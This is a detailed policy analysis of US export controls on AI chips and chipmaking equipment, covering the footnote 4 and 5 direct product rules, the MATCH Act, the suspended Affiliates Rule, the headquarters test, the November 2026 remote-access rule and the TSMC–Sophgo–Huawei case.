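The designer may have needed a licence even earlier. If it used American design software, the design itself may be subject to the EAR. Section 744.23 requires a licence to send certain Chinese companies' AI chip designs abroad for manufacturing. BIS gives nearly the same case, a company in China sending its design to a foundry in a third country, as an example of what the provision is meant to prevent.

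Now suppose the company slows the chip until it is below the limits in 3A090, and nothing else changes. The foundry still uses the same American machines, but the chip is no longer a covered product, so the advanced computing rule does not apply. The foundry can ship it without a BIS licence if no other control applies and the foundry can overcome BIS's presumption that certain advanced chips are AI chips.

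A designer listed with footnote 4 could not avoid the EAR by slowing the chip down. The footnote 4 rule has no list of products, so the American etching machine would be enough to make the slower chip subject to the EAR.

### An etching machine for a footnote 5 factory

In this example, a Malaysian company builds an etching machine at its plant in Penang for a footnote 5 factory in China. The machine falls under 3B993, one of the codes BIS created in December 2024. The company used no American design software, but the machine's control board has a chip from a Taiwanese foundry.

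1. Is the machine a covered product? The footnote 5 rule includes 3B993, so yes.
2. Does it meet the technology test? It contains a chip that BIS presumes someone made with US-based tools. Unless the company can show otherwise, yes.
3. Is a marked company involved? The factory is the buyer, so yes. The machine is subject to the EAR.
4. Does the shipment need a licence? Malaysia is not exempt, so yes.

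BIS would review the application under the policy in the factory's Entity List entry. If the entry sets no policy for this kind of sale, and a foreign machine that needs no US licence could do the same job, BIS decides case by case. This default allows for the possibility that a refusal in Malaysia would only move the sale to a supplier in an exempt country.

If the Malaysian company built the same machine in Japan and shipped it from there, the footnote 5 rule would not require a US licence, even though the machine would contain the same chip and go to the same factory. Whether the company could export it would depend on Japanese law.

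Whether the footnote 5 rule requires other sellers to get a license depends on where the machine ships from, where the seller is headquartered and the machine's export classification code.

| Export to a footnote 5 factory | Machine under 3B993 | Other machines on the footnote 5 list |
|---|---|---|
| From one of the 33 exempt countries | Licence only if the seller's headquarters or parent is in Macau or a D:5 country | No licence |
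| From South Korea, by a Korean company | Licence unless Korea has equivalent controls | No licence |
| From Malaysia, by a company headquartered in an exempt country | Licence | No licence |
| From Malaysia, by a company headquartered elsewhere | Licence | Licence |

The United States is not on the list of exempt countries, so if a Dutch company and an American company each build a less advanced machine in Malaysia for the same Chinese factory, only the American company needs a licence. BIS wrote the rules partly to put American and foreign suppliers on equal terms, but in this case they leave the American supplier worse off.

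### Where the rules break

#### Complexity

BIS acknowledges that narrow controls tend to be more complicated than broad ones, but it chose them to limit the damage to ordinary trade in chips. The exporter in Penang still needs an engineer to classify the machine, a record of where the machine's chips came from, and a lawyer to check the location of the exporter's headquarters against three lists of countries.

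Production equipment for military electronics, classified under 3B611, is not on the footnote 5 rule's product list. It can still need a licence under that footnote if it contains a US-origin chip, because the zero de minimis rule then covers it. The same machine with a Taiwanese chip instead would be outside both provisions.

BIS also had trouble with the details. In December 2024 it changed its definition of advanced memory because factories could pack memory much more densely without crossing the old limit of 18 nanometres. In the notice, BIS set one of the new limits at 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre but explained that density is measured in gigabytes, which are eight times as large. It revised the definition again the following month. When BIS issued the December rules, it was still reviewing public comments on three earlier sets of chip controls.

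#### Exempted allies and older machines

The largest gap in the rules is the exemption for allies, which covers ASML and Tokyo Electron, two of the foreign suppliers that Chinese factories most depend on. Japan added advanced lithography and other chipmaking machines to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands restricts exports of ASML's most advanced machines. The gap is therefore limited to exports that the United States would refuse but those governments allow.

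BIS expected the whole December 2024 package, including the HBM controls, to produce only 75 more licence applications a year. The low number makes sense if many of the biggest foreign suppliers were exempt and others would give up sales rather than apply for licences that BIS was likely to refuse.

Much of what allied governments still allow is older equipment. In 2025 ASML sold 279 of its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography systems and 48 of its newest extreme ultraviolet ones worldwide, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The footnote 5 rule covers many less advanced machines, but those from an exempt country usually do not need a US licence.

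A Chinese company can also order machines for an older factory and use them in an advanced one. BIS added red flags for this in 2024, including an old factory ordering a machine more advanced than it needs and a new customer whose senior engineers also work for a listed company. If a bridge or tunnel connects two buildings and one makes advanced chips, the supplier must treat both as a single advanced factory unless BIS confirms otherwise. These warnings are sensible, but they depend on a salesperson noticing the problem and being willing to risk the order.

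#### Spare parts and servicing

The December 2024 rules cover some parts specially designed for the listed machines. The footnote 5 rule does not cover a foreign-made pump or valve that meets none of the listed descriptions, even if the machine cannot run without it.

Both December 2024 rules also apply only to physical goods, whereas footnotes 1 and 4 can cover software and technology too. If a Dutch engineer visits a Chinese factory to adjust a machine and brings no controlled parts or US technology, neither 2024 rule covers the visit. BIS separately restricts US persons' support for some shipments of machines that are not subject to the EAR, but a toolmaker may be able to send an engineer who is not a US person.

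BIS created a licence exception to keep some older factories running. It covers listed factories that do not make advanced chips, and one company was eligible at first. A supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping and confirm every year that the factory is not using the equipment for advanced chips. The supplier cannot use the exception to maintain the more advanced machines already in the factory. A supplier whose foreign-made parts are not subject to the EAR does not need the exception.

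### The bills before Congress

The main bill that would widen these rules is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 (Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version.

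According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the bill would ban exports of DUV immersion lithography machines to any buyer in China. It would also restrict five named Chinese chip companies by statute. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which the United States would expand the direct product rule without them. An amendment removed the original bill's China-wide ban on cryogenic etching tools.

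The bill would address most of the gaps in the 2024 rules. It covers older machines, and its title, as given in the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), includes components as well as equipment. The Dutch technology news site IO+ reports in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) that the bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines in China. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Ricketts called the current controls a "patchwork" that China gets around with front companies. A countrywide ban is a good answer to that complaint, because a front company in China would face the same ban as the factory behind it, though the ban would do less about front companies in other countries.

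BIS probably does not need a new law to bring ASML's machines under the EAR. Most of the machines on the two lists would already meet the technology test because they contain chips. BIS could require licences for them by removing the Netherlands from its list of exempt countries. The MATCH Act would take that choice away from the agency. It would also make the controls harder for a later administration to relax, which ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* treats as the main departure from the present system. That would help if a president wanted to trade the controls away in negotiations with China, but it would be a problem if the technical limits became outdated and BIS could not easily change them.

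Diplomacy would still come first. A June amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have given officials 120 days after enactment to report to Congress on their talks with allied supplier countries. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML and Japan's Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets.

The MATCH Act's chances changed quickly in early December 2026. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill the same day. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the MATCH Act was in the House's final version of the defence bill and that Congress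 was on track to pass it within days. The MATCH Act was not yet law as of that date.

The defence bill includes two other export control measures, but they mainly concern licensing and tracking chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act would make companies track advanced AI processors to prevent smuggling. Neither measure needs a broader direct product rule for AI chips if § 734.9(h) already applies worldwide.

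## Reaching unlisted companies through their owners and headquarters

A company on the Entity List can set up other companies that are not on it. Until September 2025, BIS applied a company's listing to its branches and subsidiaries only if they were not "legally distinct" from it. A branch in the same country was legally part of the listed company, so the listing covered it even if it traded under another name. A subsidiary was a separate company, so even if the listed company owned every share, sellers could treat it as an ordinary customer unless BIS had listed it too.

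Suppose a listed chip designer in Shanghai wanted EAR99 test instruments from California. The seller needed a licence to ship them to the designer's branch in Chengdu, but not to its wholly owned subsidiary next door unless the seller knew that the subsidiary would pass them to the designer. A subsidiary planning to do so had no reason to tell the seller.

Most entries also covered a party only in the country under which it was listed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), only three listed parties had a worldwide licence requirement. A company's listing under China did not cover its sales office in Malaysia unless BIS had also listed that office or the seller had information that the goods were for the Chinese company.

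Kharon, a company that sells data businesses use to check their customers, found that some companies responded to being listed by setting up new subsidiaries that faced no US trade restrictions. One of its two case studies is Biren, a Shanghai chip designer that BIS had listed together with more than half a dozen subsidiaries. Older subsidiaries could also be useful to a listed company if they were not listed themselves. Inspur's stayed off the list for two years after their parent was added.

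Sayari's *BIS50* (2025) describes Harxon, a satellite communications company that belongs to the listed navigation company Beijing BDStar. BDStar has majority stakes in more than a dozen Chinese companies. After the full invasion of Ukraine, Harxon made over 60 shipments to Russian buyers, all of goods on a list of items that Western governments especially want to keep from Russia. The case is evidence that the old standard left some risky companies free to buy. It is not evidence that BDStar was using Harxon as a front, and Sayari does not accuse Harxon of passing American goods to BDStar.

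### The Affiliates Rule

On 29 September 2025 BIS replaced the old standard with the Affiliates Rule. It has since suspended the rule, which could return in the same form in January 2027. Under the rule, a foreign company faces Entity List restrictions automatically if listed parties own at least 50 percent of it. BIS took this threshold from the Treasury, which has long used it to extend sanctions to companies owned by sanctioned parties. The rule also applies entries worldwide, so it covers a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia.

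BIS applied the same test to the Military End-User List and to parties under certain Treasury sanctions. It adds together stakes held by parties on different lists. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives the example of a company in which an Entity List party and a Military End-User List party each own 25 percent. The rule covers that company and subjects it to the stricter of the two owners' restrictions.

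The rule does not cover US companies, whoever owns them. It also leaves out companies whose only connection to the list is an owner at a listed address, because thousands of unrelated businesses may register at the same office. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) points out that the rule also excludes subsidiaries of companies that are only on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

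#### Two listed owners

Suppose two listed companies own shares in an unlisted joint venture. Company P owns 30 percent, Company Q owns 25 percent, and unlisted investors own the rest. Sellers need a licence to send P anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. For Q, they need a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

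Neither P nor Q owns half of the venture, but together they own 55 percent, so the rule covers it. P's licence terms apply to the venture because they are stricter than Q's. A seller would need a licence to ship even an EAR99 instrument to the venture, and BIS would presume that the application should be denied. The result would be the same if P and Q swapped stakes.

| P's stake (strict terms) | Q's stake (lighter terms) | Combined | Result for the venture |
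|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 55% | Covered, on P's terms |
| 25% | 30% | 55% | Covered, on P's terms |
| 1% | 49% | 50% | Covered, on P's terms |
| 30% | 15% | 45% | Not covered, but a warning sign for sellers |

A legal commentary on Mondaq also notes that an owner with a 1 percent stake can set the terms for the whole company. Sellers to the venture cannot use a licence exception if only one of its listed owners qualifies for it.

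#### A chain of companies

When ownership is indirect, the seller starts at the top of the chain and checks whether the rule covers each company in turn. In one of BIS's answers to exporters, which Baker McKenzie reproduces, listed Company A owns 50 percent of Company B, and B owns 50 percent of Company C. The rule covers B because A owns half of it. The rule then treats B like a listed company, so it also covers C.

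A's economic share of C is only 25 percent (50 percent of 50 percent), but the rule does not multiply the stakes. If C owned half of Company D, the rule would cover D too, although A's share of D would be only 12.5 percent. If A instead owned 49 percent of B, and B owned all of C, A's economic share of C would be 49 percent, but the rule would cover neither B nor C, assuming they had no other listed owners.

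Ownership can be hard to see from a company's name. Kharon found that Shanghai Suochen, a listed company, owns 55 percent of the software developer Ningbo Masijie through a wholly owned subsidiary. Sayari's other example is Latamfiberhome, an Ecuadorian cable company that is 51 percent owned by the listed Chinese firm Fiberhome. Sayari describes it as having no outward sign of a foreign parent, though its name contains "fiberhome".

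#### Minority stakes and unknown stakes

A listed party's stake of less than 50 percent does not trigger the rule by itself. But BIS treats a significant minority stake, and other close ties such as shared board members, as a red flag. The seller must then check more carefully whether the goods are likely to reach the listed owner.

A seller that knows a customer has a listed owner must find out how much of the customer that owner holds. If the seller cannot, it must treat the customer as covered and get a licence whenever the owner's entry requires one. Otherwise a listed company could avoid the rule by hiding the size of its stake.

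The test is based on ownership, not control. A listed company that holds 49 percent of an affiliate and appoints all its directors does not bring the affiliate under the rule, although the End-User Review Committee can still list the affiliate by name. The rule also does not extend from a listed company to its parent, so an unlisted parent can set up a sister company that the rule does not cover. BIS advises caution with parents of listed companies but does not require a licence on that ground alone.

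#### How a footnote passes to an affiliate

The footnotes of an affiliate's listed owners also apply to the affiliate. In BIS's example, one owner with footnote 3, which marks certain Russian and Belarusian military users, holds 35 percent of a company, and another with footnote 1 holds 15 percent. The direct product rules for both footnotes apply to sales to the company, although neither owner has a majority.

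The Affiliates Rule can therefore bring foreign-made goods under the EAR as well as restrict more buyers. For example, if a server company listed with a footnote 4 designation sets up a new subsidiary while the rule is in force, a Taiwanese foundry that uses American machines needs a licence to make even a simple chip for the subsidiary. When the rule is suspended, the foundry needs a licence under footnote 4 only if it knows that the listed parent is involved in the deal or that the chip will go into something the parent makes, buys or orders.

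### How many companies the rule would cover

The estimates come from companies that sell ownership data, and the rule would increase demand for their products. WireScreen (2025), which published the clearest method, used its ownership records as of 18 October 2025 to count companies at least 50 percent owned by listed or sanctioned parties, alone or together. It found more than 20,000 in China, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List.

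That total includes companies that have closed or lost their registration, so fewer can place an order. WireScreen also found that only about a third of the companies on the Entity List have an active subsidiary above the threshold.

In June 2025, when the list had 3,396 parties and BIS had not yet issued the rule, Kharon estimated that a 50 percent test would cover thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions. Most were in Russia and China, but Kharon found hundreds more in places including the EU, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan. Sayari writes of "tens of thousands" of companies on one page and "thousands" on another, and explains neither figure.

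BIS expected only 245 more licence applications a year. That is compatible with the larger estimates, since many subsidiaries never buy goods subject to the EAR and many sellers would drop a covered customer rather than apply for a licence they expected BIS to refuse. The number of covered companies is therefore a poor guide to the amount of trade affected.

### Six weeks in force, then suspended

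The rule took effect on the day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it. In its first press release, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), BIS wrongly stated that the restrictions would generally begin 60 days after publication, and later corrected this to "immediately effective". BIS also issued a temporary licence meant to last about 60 days, but it covered only shipments to certain partner countries and sales involving joint ventures with American or partner-country companies. BIS gave two expiry dates for the licence in the same notice, 28 November and 1 December.

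Neither expiry date mattered, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the whole rule, including the temporary licence, from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. The rule and the licence had been in force for only six weeks. On 5 November 2026 BIS filed a second suspension, which took effect on 9 November. The notice's summary says this suspension lasts "through" 10 January 2027, but the section on dates says "until". It is therefore unclear whether the rule would return on the 10th or the 11th, and a cautious exporter would assume the 10th.

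The January date was still in place in early December 2026. Unless BIS acts again, the Affiliates Rule will automatically come back into force then. In the meantime, the "legally distinct" standard applies.

BIS gave no reason for the extension in its notice. *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (DIGITIMES, 2026) connects it to the truce with Beijing, and *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026) reports that China has extended its own suspension of some limits on mineral exports to the United States until 27 January. The truce is the most likely explanation. In September 2025, after consulting four other departments, BIS concluded that the old standard did not adequately protect national security, but it restored that standard six weeks later without withdrawing the conclusion. Exporters' complaints are an unlikely reason, because BIS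 wrote in the second notice that it had not considered the public comments on the rule.

### The argument over compliance

Supporters of the rule argue that Chinese companies have set up subsidiaries faster than Commerce could list them, according to The Wire China. BIS made the same point and added that it had spent a great deal of effort on follow-up rules naming affiliates one at a time. The halt in listings after October 2025 strengthens this argument, because an automatic rule would have covered new subsidiaries even in a year when BIS listed almost no one. But the same truce that probably discouraged new listings also seems to have led to the rule's suspension, so an automatic rule does not protect against a political decision to hold back.

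The main objection is that sellers cannot always find out who owns their customers. Under the old standard, a seller could check a customer's name against a published list. The US government's combined screening list does not include companies that are covered only through their owners, and BIS itself describes ownership in some countries as opaque and accurate data as limited. Yet liability is strict, so a seller can break the rule without knowing that its customer has a listed owner, though the seller's knowledge affects the size of the penalty. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* notes that strict liability applied from the first day.

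BIS replied that exporters should already be checking ownership to comply with Treasury sanctions. That is fair for a large American bank or chip company, but less so for a small distributor in Malaysia that resells American instruments. Treasury sanctions mainly bind US persons and dealings in the United States, whereas the EAR apply to reexports by anyone.

BIS's guidance also left open how much checking is enough, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. The firm hoped that a small exporter could satisfy BIS with the results of a public internet search and a statement that the exporter lacked the US government's resources.

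An affiliate can ask the End-User Review Committee to exclude it by changing its owner's entry. BIS expected about 35 such requests a year, including those for the Military End-User List. Any change to an entry requires a unanimous vote, so one department could block an exclusion even for a company that poses no risk.

There is a strong case for covering majority-owned subsidiaries, because a listing is of little use if a company can avoid it by registering a subsidiary. It is much harder to justify applying the restrictions on a 1 percent shareholder to the entire company, since such a shareholder has no obvious way to obtain the goods. BIS could ease the burden on small exporters by publishing the names of the affiliates it knows about, and it said it might give some such guidance. Compiling a full list, however, would require much of the work that the rule was supposed to save.

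### The headquarters test

For AI chips, BIS has also applied a separate headquarters test since November 2023. It covers any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5, even if neither the buyer nor its parent is on the Entity List.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule therefore matters little for AI chips going to Chinese groups and much more for other goods. The table covers a case where the listed owner's entry applies to everything subject to the EAR and no other control applies to the instrument.

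| Unlisted buyer | Goods | Affiliates Rule suspended | Affiliates Rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai company, 60% owned by a listed Chinese company | EAR99 instrument from California | No licence | Licence |
| The same company | H200 chips | Licence | Licence |
| French subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese company | EAR99 instrument from California | No licence | No licence |
| The same subsidiary | H200 chips | Licence | Licence |

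The headquarters test is broader than the Affiliates Rule because it covers Chinese groups that have done nothing to warrant a listing. It can also cover companies that most people wouldn't think of as Chinese, such as a long-established European firm that a Chinese group has bought. When a company's ownership is in dispute, as with Megaspeed, the legality of past sales can depend on who its ultimate parent is.

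#### The guidance of 31 May 2026

On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", began circulating in Washington. It argued that the Trump administration's enforcement decisions had left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced AI chips. Two days later, BIS published guidance on overseas subsidiaries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) quotes the guidance as saying that companies "must continue to obtain an export license" when the end user or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

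The confusion began with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which reorganised the licence requirements for AI chips and moved some to another part of the regulations. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally restore the earlier text. Compliance staff then had to decide whether BIS was still enforcing the older controls that the rule had absorbed. Some Chinese technology companies had subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere that bought chips assuming they needed no licence.

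BIS says the headquarters test has applied continuously since November 2023, so there was never a gap. Some Trump administration officials privately disagreed, according to Tech Times, citing Bloomberg. They spent the following week arguing over whether the administration had accidentally opened the gap and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

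BIS's use of "continue" implies that the requirement had always applied. If so, anyone who sold to these subsidiaries without a licence broke the law, and BIS could investigate sales going back to 2023. If the guidance had created a new requirement, earlier sales might have been legal.

BIS probably has the better legal argument. A promise not to enforce a rule does not repeal it, and the AI Diffusion Rule required licences for AI chips almost everywhere, which would include a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. The regulations therefore contained some kind of licence requirement throughout. Any gap was in enforcement, but BIS was responsible for the confusion, because a seller could reasonably have understood its announcement to mean that it would not enforce that requirement.

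Tech Times puts the possible gap at nearly 18 months, but by its own dates only a year passed between the non-enforcement announcement and the guidance. Even counting from January 2025, when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the period was less than 17 months.

### The November 2026 rule

The guidance dealt with Chinese companies that bought chips abroad. It did not stop them from renting chips that someone else owned, which BIS had treated as outside the EAR since 2009. BIS addressed renting in the interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule made four main changes:

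- **Rented computing power.** Sellers need a licence to supply AI chips to data centres that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.
- **Destinations.** AI chips need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule also restores the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.
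- **Chip manufacturing.** Foundries and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for certain designers is not a controlled AI chip.
- **The AI Diffusion Rule.** BIS formally removed most of it, which should prevent a repeat of the argument in May.

Executive Order 14434 required the rule's change of wording from "AI" to "SI" (super intelligence), which has no effect on which chips are covered.

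It was unusual for the Treasury and the National Security Council to write a BIS rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who responded, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

#### The five countries

The destination requirement applies to a German company that builds a data centre in Singapore, even if it has no Chinese customers. An American company, or a buyer with an American parent, can build one in any of these five countries without a licence if the exporter files the required reports. A buyer with a Chinese parent is subject to the controls anywhere in the world.

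The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. It said it might put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List.

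#### When a data centre needs a licence

BIS restricted the chips going to data centres that will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies covered by the headquarters test, but it did not declare that renting out a computer is an export. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley Rein therefore concludes that BIS has narrowed its earlier position on cloud computing but not completely reversed it. The control appears not to cover chips that stay in data centres in the United States, since no one exports them.

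The threshold is equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The fastest version of the H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips**

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. The number is the same for the H200, which has more memory but the same rated speed. (The minimum of 572 given earlier came from the speed limit in the January licensing policy, which is higher than the H200's actual speed.) Commerce approved the sale of 4,000 AI chips to BYD alone, more than five times as many as those 95 servers hold.

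The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of "linked" data centres that share work and data over a network. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and another 500 in Thailand. Each centre provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the two are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the control applies. A company could therefore stay under the threshold by spreading its work across several unconnected centres. It would be awkward to train one large model this way, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but much easier to run many copies of a finished model.

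The control covers AI chips and products that contain them, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Sellers cannot avoid it by building an American chip into a foreign server, because the de minimis rule does not exempt such a server. An operator that takes on a large Chinese customer after delivery needs a licence even if it was not a party to the original sale.

BIS reviews these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies when a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary tries to buy H200s itself. The difference makes some sense, because an independent operator keeps the chips and can cut off a customer. But a company that wants to train a model needs the computing power and may not care who owns the machines.

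#### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos a user sees, because it decided that they do not pose the same security threat as advanced AI models. The exemption protects a large, ordinary business, but it depends on what the customer does with the chips, which can also train a language model. An operator that only rents out machines may not be able to tell how its customer is using them.

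#### The deadline for existing customers

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies before 19 November 2026 must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or they "face future export restrictions". An application alone is not enough. BIS took an average of 62 days to process applications in 2025, so at that speed an operator would have to apply by about 17 December.

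The threat to future supplies is serious for a business that has to keep buying new chips. The legal position on existing data centres is more doubtful. According to Morrison Foerster, several of BIS's statements about earlier deployments that served Chinese companies remotely are "contestable". BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the headquarters test, but an operator that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 advice has a good argument that the control is new and that its earlier rentals were legal.

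## Proving that a foreign-made chip is covered, and punishing violations

The direct product rules depend on facts that nobody can learn by examining a finished chip. An engineer with a good microscope can often identify the foundry that made a chip and estimate its number of transistors, but cannot tell whether the foundry used a tester built with American technology, who really commissioned the design, or which data centre will run the chip next year. Even the speed may be uncertain, because a packaging firm can join several slower pieces of silicon, called dies, into one fast processor. BIS has few people abroad to find these things out, so it has left most of the checking to sellers. For the most advanced chips, it now presumes that the rules apply unless the seller can show otherwise.

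### What counts as knowledge

Many of the rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of who is buying or what the goods are for. Part 772 of the EAR defines knowledge to include both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes the standard as including reason to know.

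Suppose a trading company in Singapore orders a simple chip from a Taiwanese foundry. The company has no website, offers more than the market price and asks the foundry to copy an engineer with a Huawei email address on its messages. Nobody has said the chip is for Huawei, but the foundry would struggle to argue that it did not know.

Knowledge matters more for foreign-made goods than for American ones. The footnote 1 rule brings the Taiwanese chip under the EAR only if the foundry knows that Huawei is involved, so a foundry that doesn't know has not broken that rule. An American-made chip is subject to the EAR whatever the seller knows, and BIS can fine a seller who did not know that the customer was listed. In a criminal case, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted wilfully.

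BIS publishes a list of warning signs, or red flags, and added eight in December 2024. One concerns a request to service a machine that a supplier built for a customer BIS has since listed. Another concerns a machine that someone altered after export to do more advanced work that would normally need a licence. A seller who sees a red flag must look into it and ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination. If the answers do not resolve the concern, the seller should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. BIS also warns sellers not to "self-blind", for example by discouraging customers from telling them where the goods will go.

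The most important warning sign for foundries, introduced in October 2023, was a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Such a chip was very likely to need a licence, whatever the customer claimed about its speed. Within a year it was clear that this warning sign was not enough.

### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC said it had shipped nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. Two people told Reuters that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer (The Japan Times, 2025). Sophgo is an ally of Bitmain, which supplies cryptocurrency-mining hardware (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*). Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

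John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to BIS in August 2026 that TSMC had produced about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a figure he took from the research firm SemiAnalysis. He put the number of dies that reached Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in the "millions", and TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* puts it at nearly three million. If both figures are right, TSMC received around $170 for each die. Both are outside estimates, and the true number could be much higher or lower.

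TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery. Taiwan News reported that the Commerce Department told TSMC in November 2024 to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI-capable chips made at 7 nanometres or below. Moolenaar calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei, which is a stronger claim than BIS made when it listed Sophgo in January 2025.

#### Would TSMC be liable?

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. The law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, so a $500 million transaction could bring a $1 billion penalty. In February Jeffrey Kessler, then awaiting confirmation as head of BIS, had told senators that the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei were "a huge concern", according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

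BIS could argue the case in two ways. Under the footnote 1 rule, it would have to show that TSMC knew the dies were for Huawei, at least under the broad definition of knowledge. Under the advanced computing rule, it would have to show that the dies were fast enough to fall under ECCN 3A090 and that TSMC knew they were going to China or to a company headquartered there, regardless of Huawei's role.

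The second argument looks easier for BIS, since Sophgo never hid that it was Chinese, but it depends on how fast the dies were when they left TSMC, before packaging. When BIS tightened the rules in January 2025, it conceded that its warning signs and guidance had "not fully ensured" that foundries could tell whether a chip was over the limits, and TSMC can fairly cite that in its defense. Still, an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars for advanced dies from a little-known designer deserved a closer look than it seems to have had.

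TSMC says it has always complied with the rules and is cooperating. BIS normally opens such a case by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations, the value of the transactions and a proposed penalty. The company then has 30 days to respond. BIS had taken no formal action by April 2025. In August 2026, almost two years after TechInsights opened the processor, Moolenaar's letter still described the $1 billion as a potential penalty. The usual time limit for a civil penalty is five years, so BIS has until 2028 or 2029 to act on sales made in 2023 and 2024.

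### The presumption about advanced chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to the Sophgo problem with its foundry due diligence rule, formally titled *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and foundries had until the end of that month to comply.

The old approach had relied on a foundry judging whether a chip was over the limits in 3A090. The main limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is also covered if it packs enough of that performance into each square millimetre. BIS listed the reasons why a foundry might get this wrong:

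- A customer can lie about how fast the chip is.
- A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can still be over the limits, and the 2023 warning sign gave foundries no help with those.
- A customer can order dies just under the warning level and have another company combine them.
- The foundry's contract may forbid it to study the design file, and it is hard to work out a chip's performance from the file anyway.

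BIS therefore turned to things that a foundry can measure. If a foundry or packaging firm exports a logic chip (one that processes data rather than storing it) made at the 16- or 14-nanometre level or below, or with transistors that are not flat, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and was designed or marketed for data centres. This presumption covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI, including those in phones.

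#### Ways to rebut it

A foundry can get rid of the presumption by relying on who designed the chip or on how many transistors the finished package contains.

| Evidence | What the 2025 rule required | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | BIS has vetted the designer and put it on a list | Still available |
| Authorised designer | Headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, no parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and vetting information that the foundry passes to BIS | Still available |
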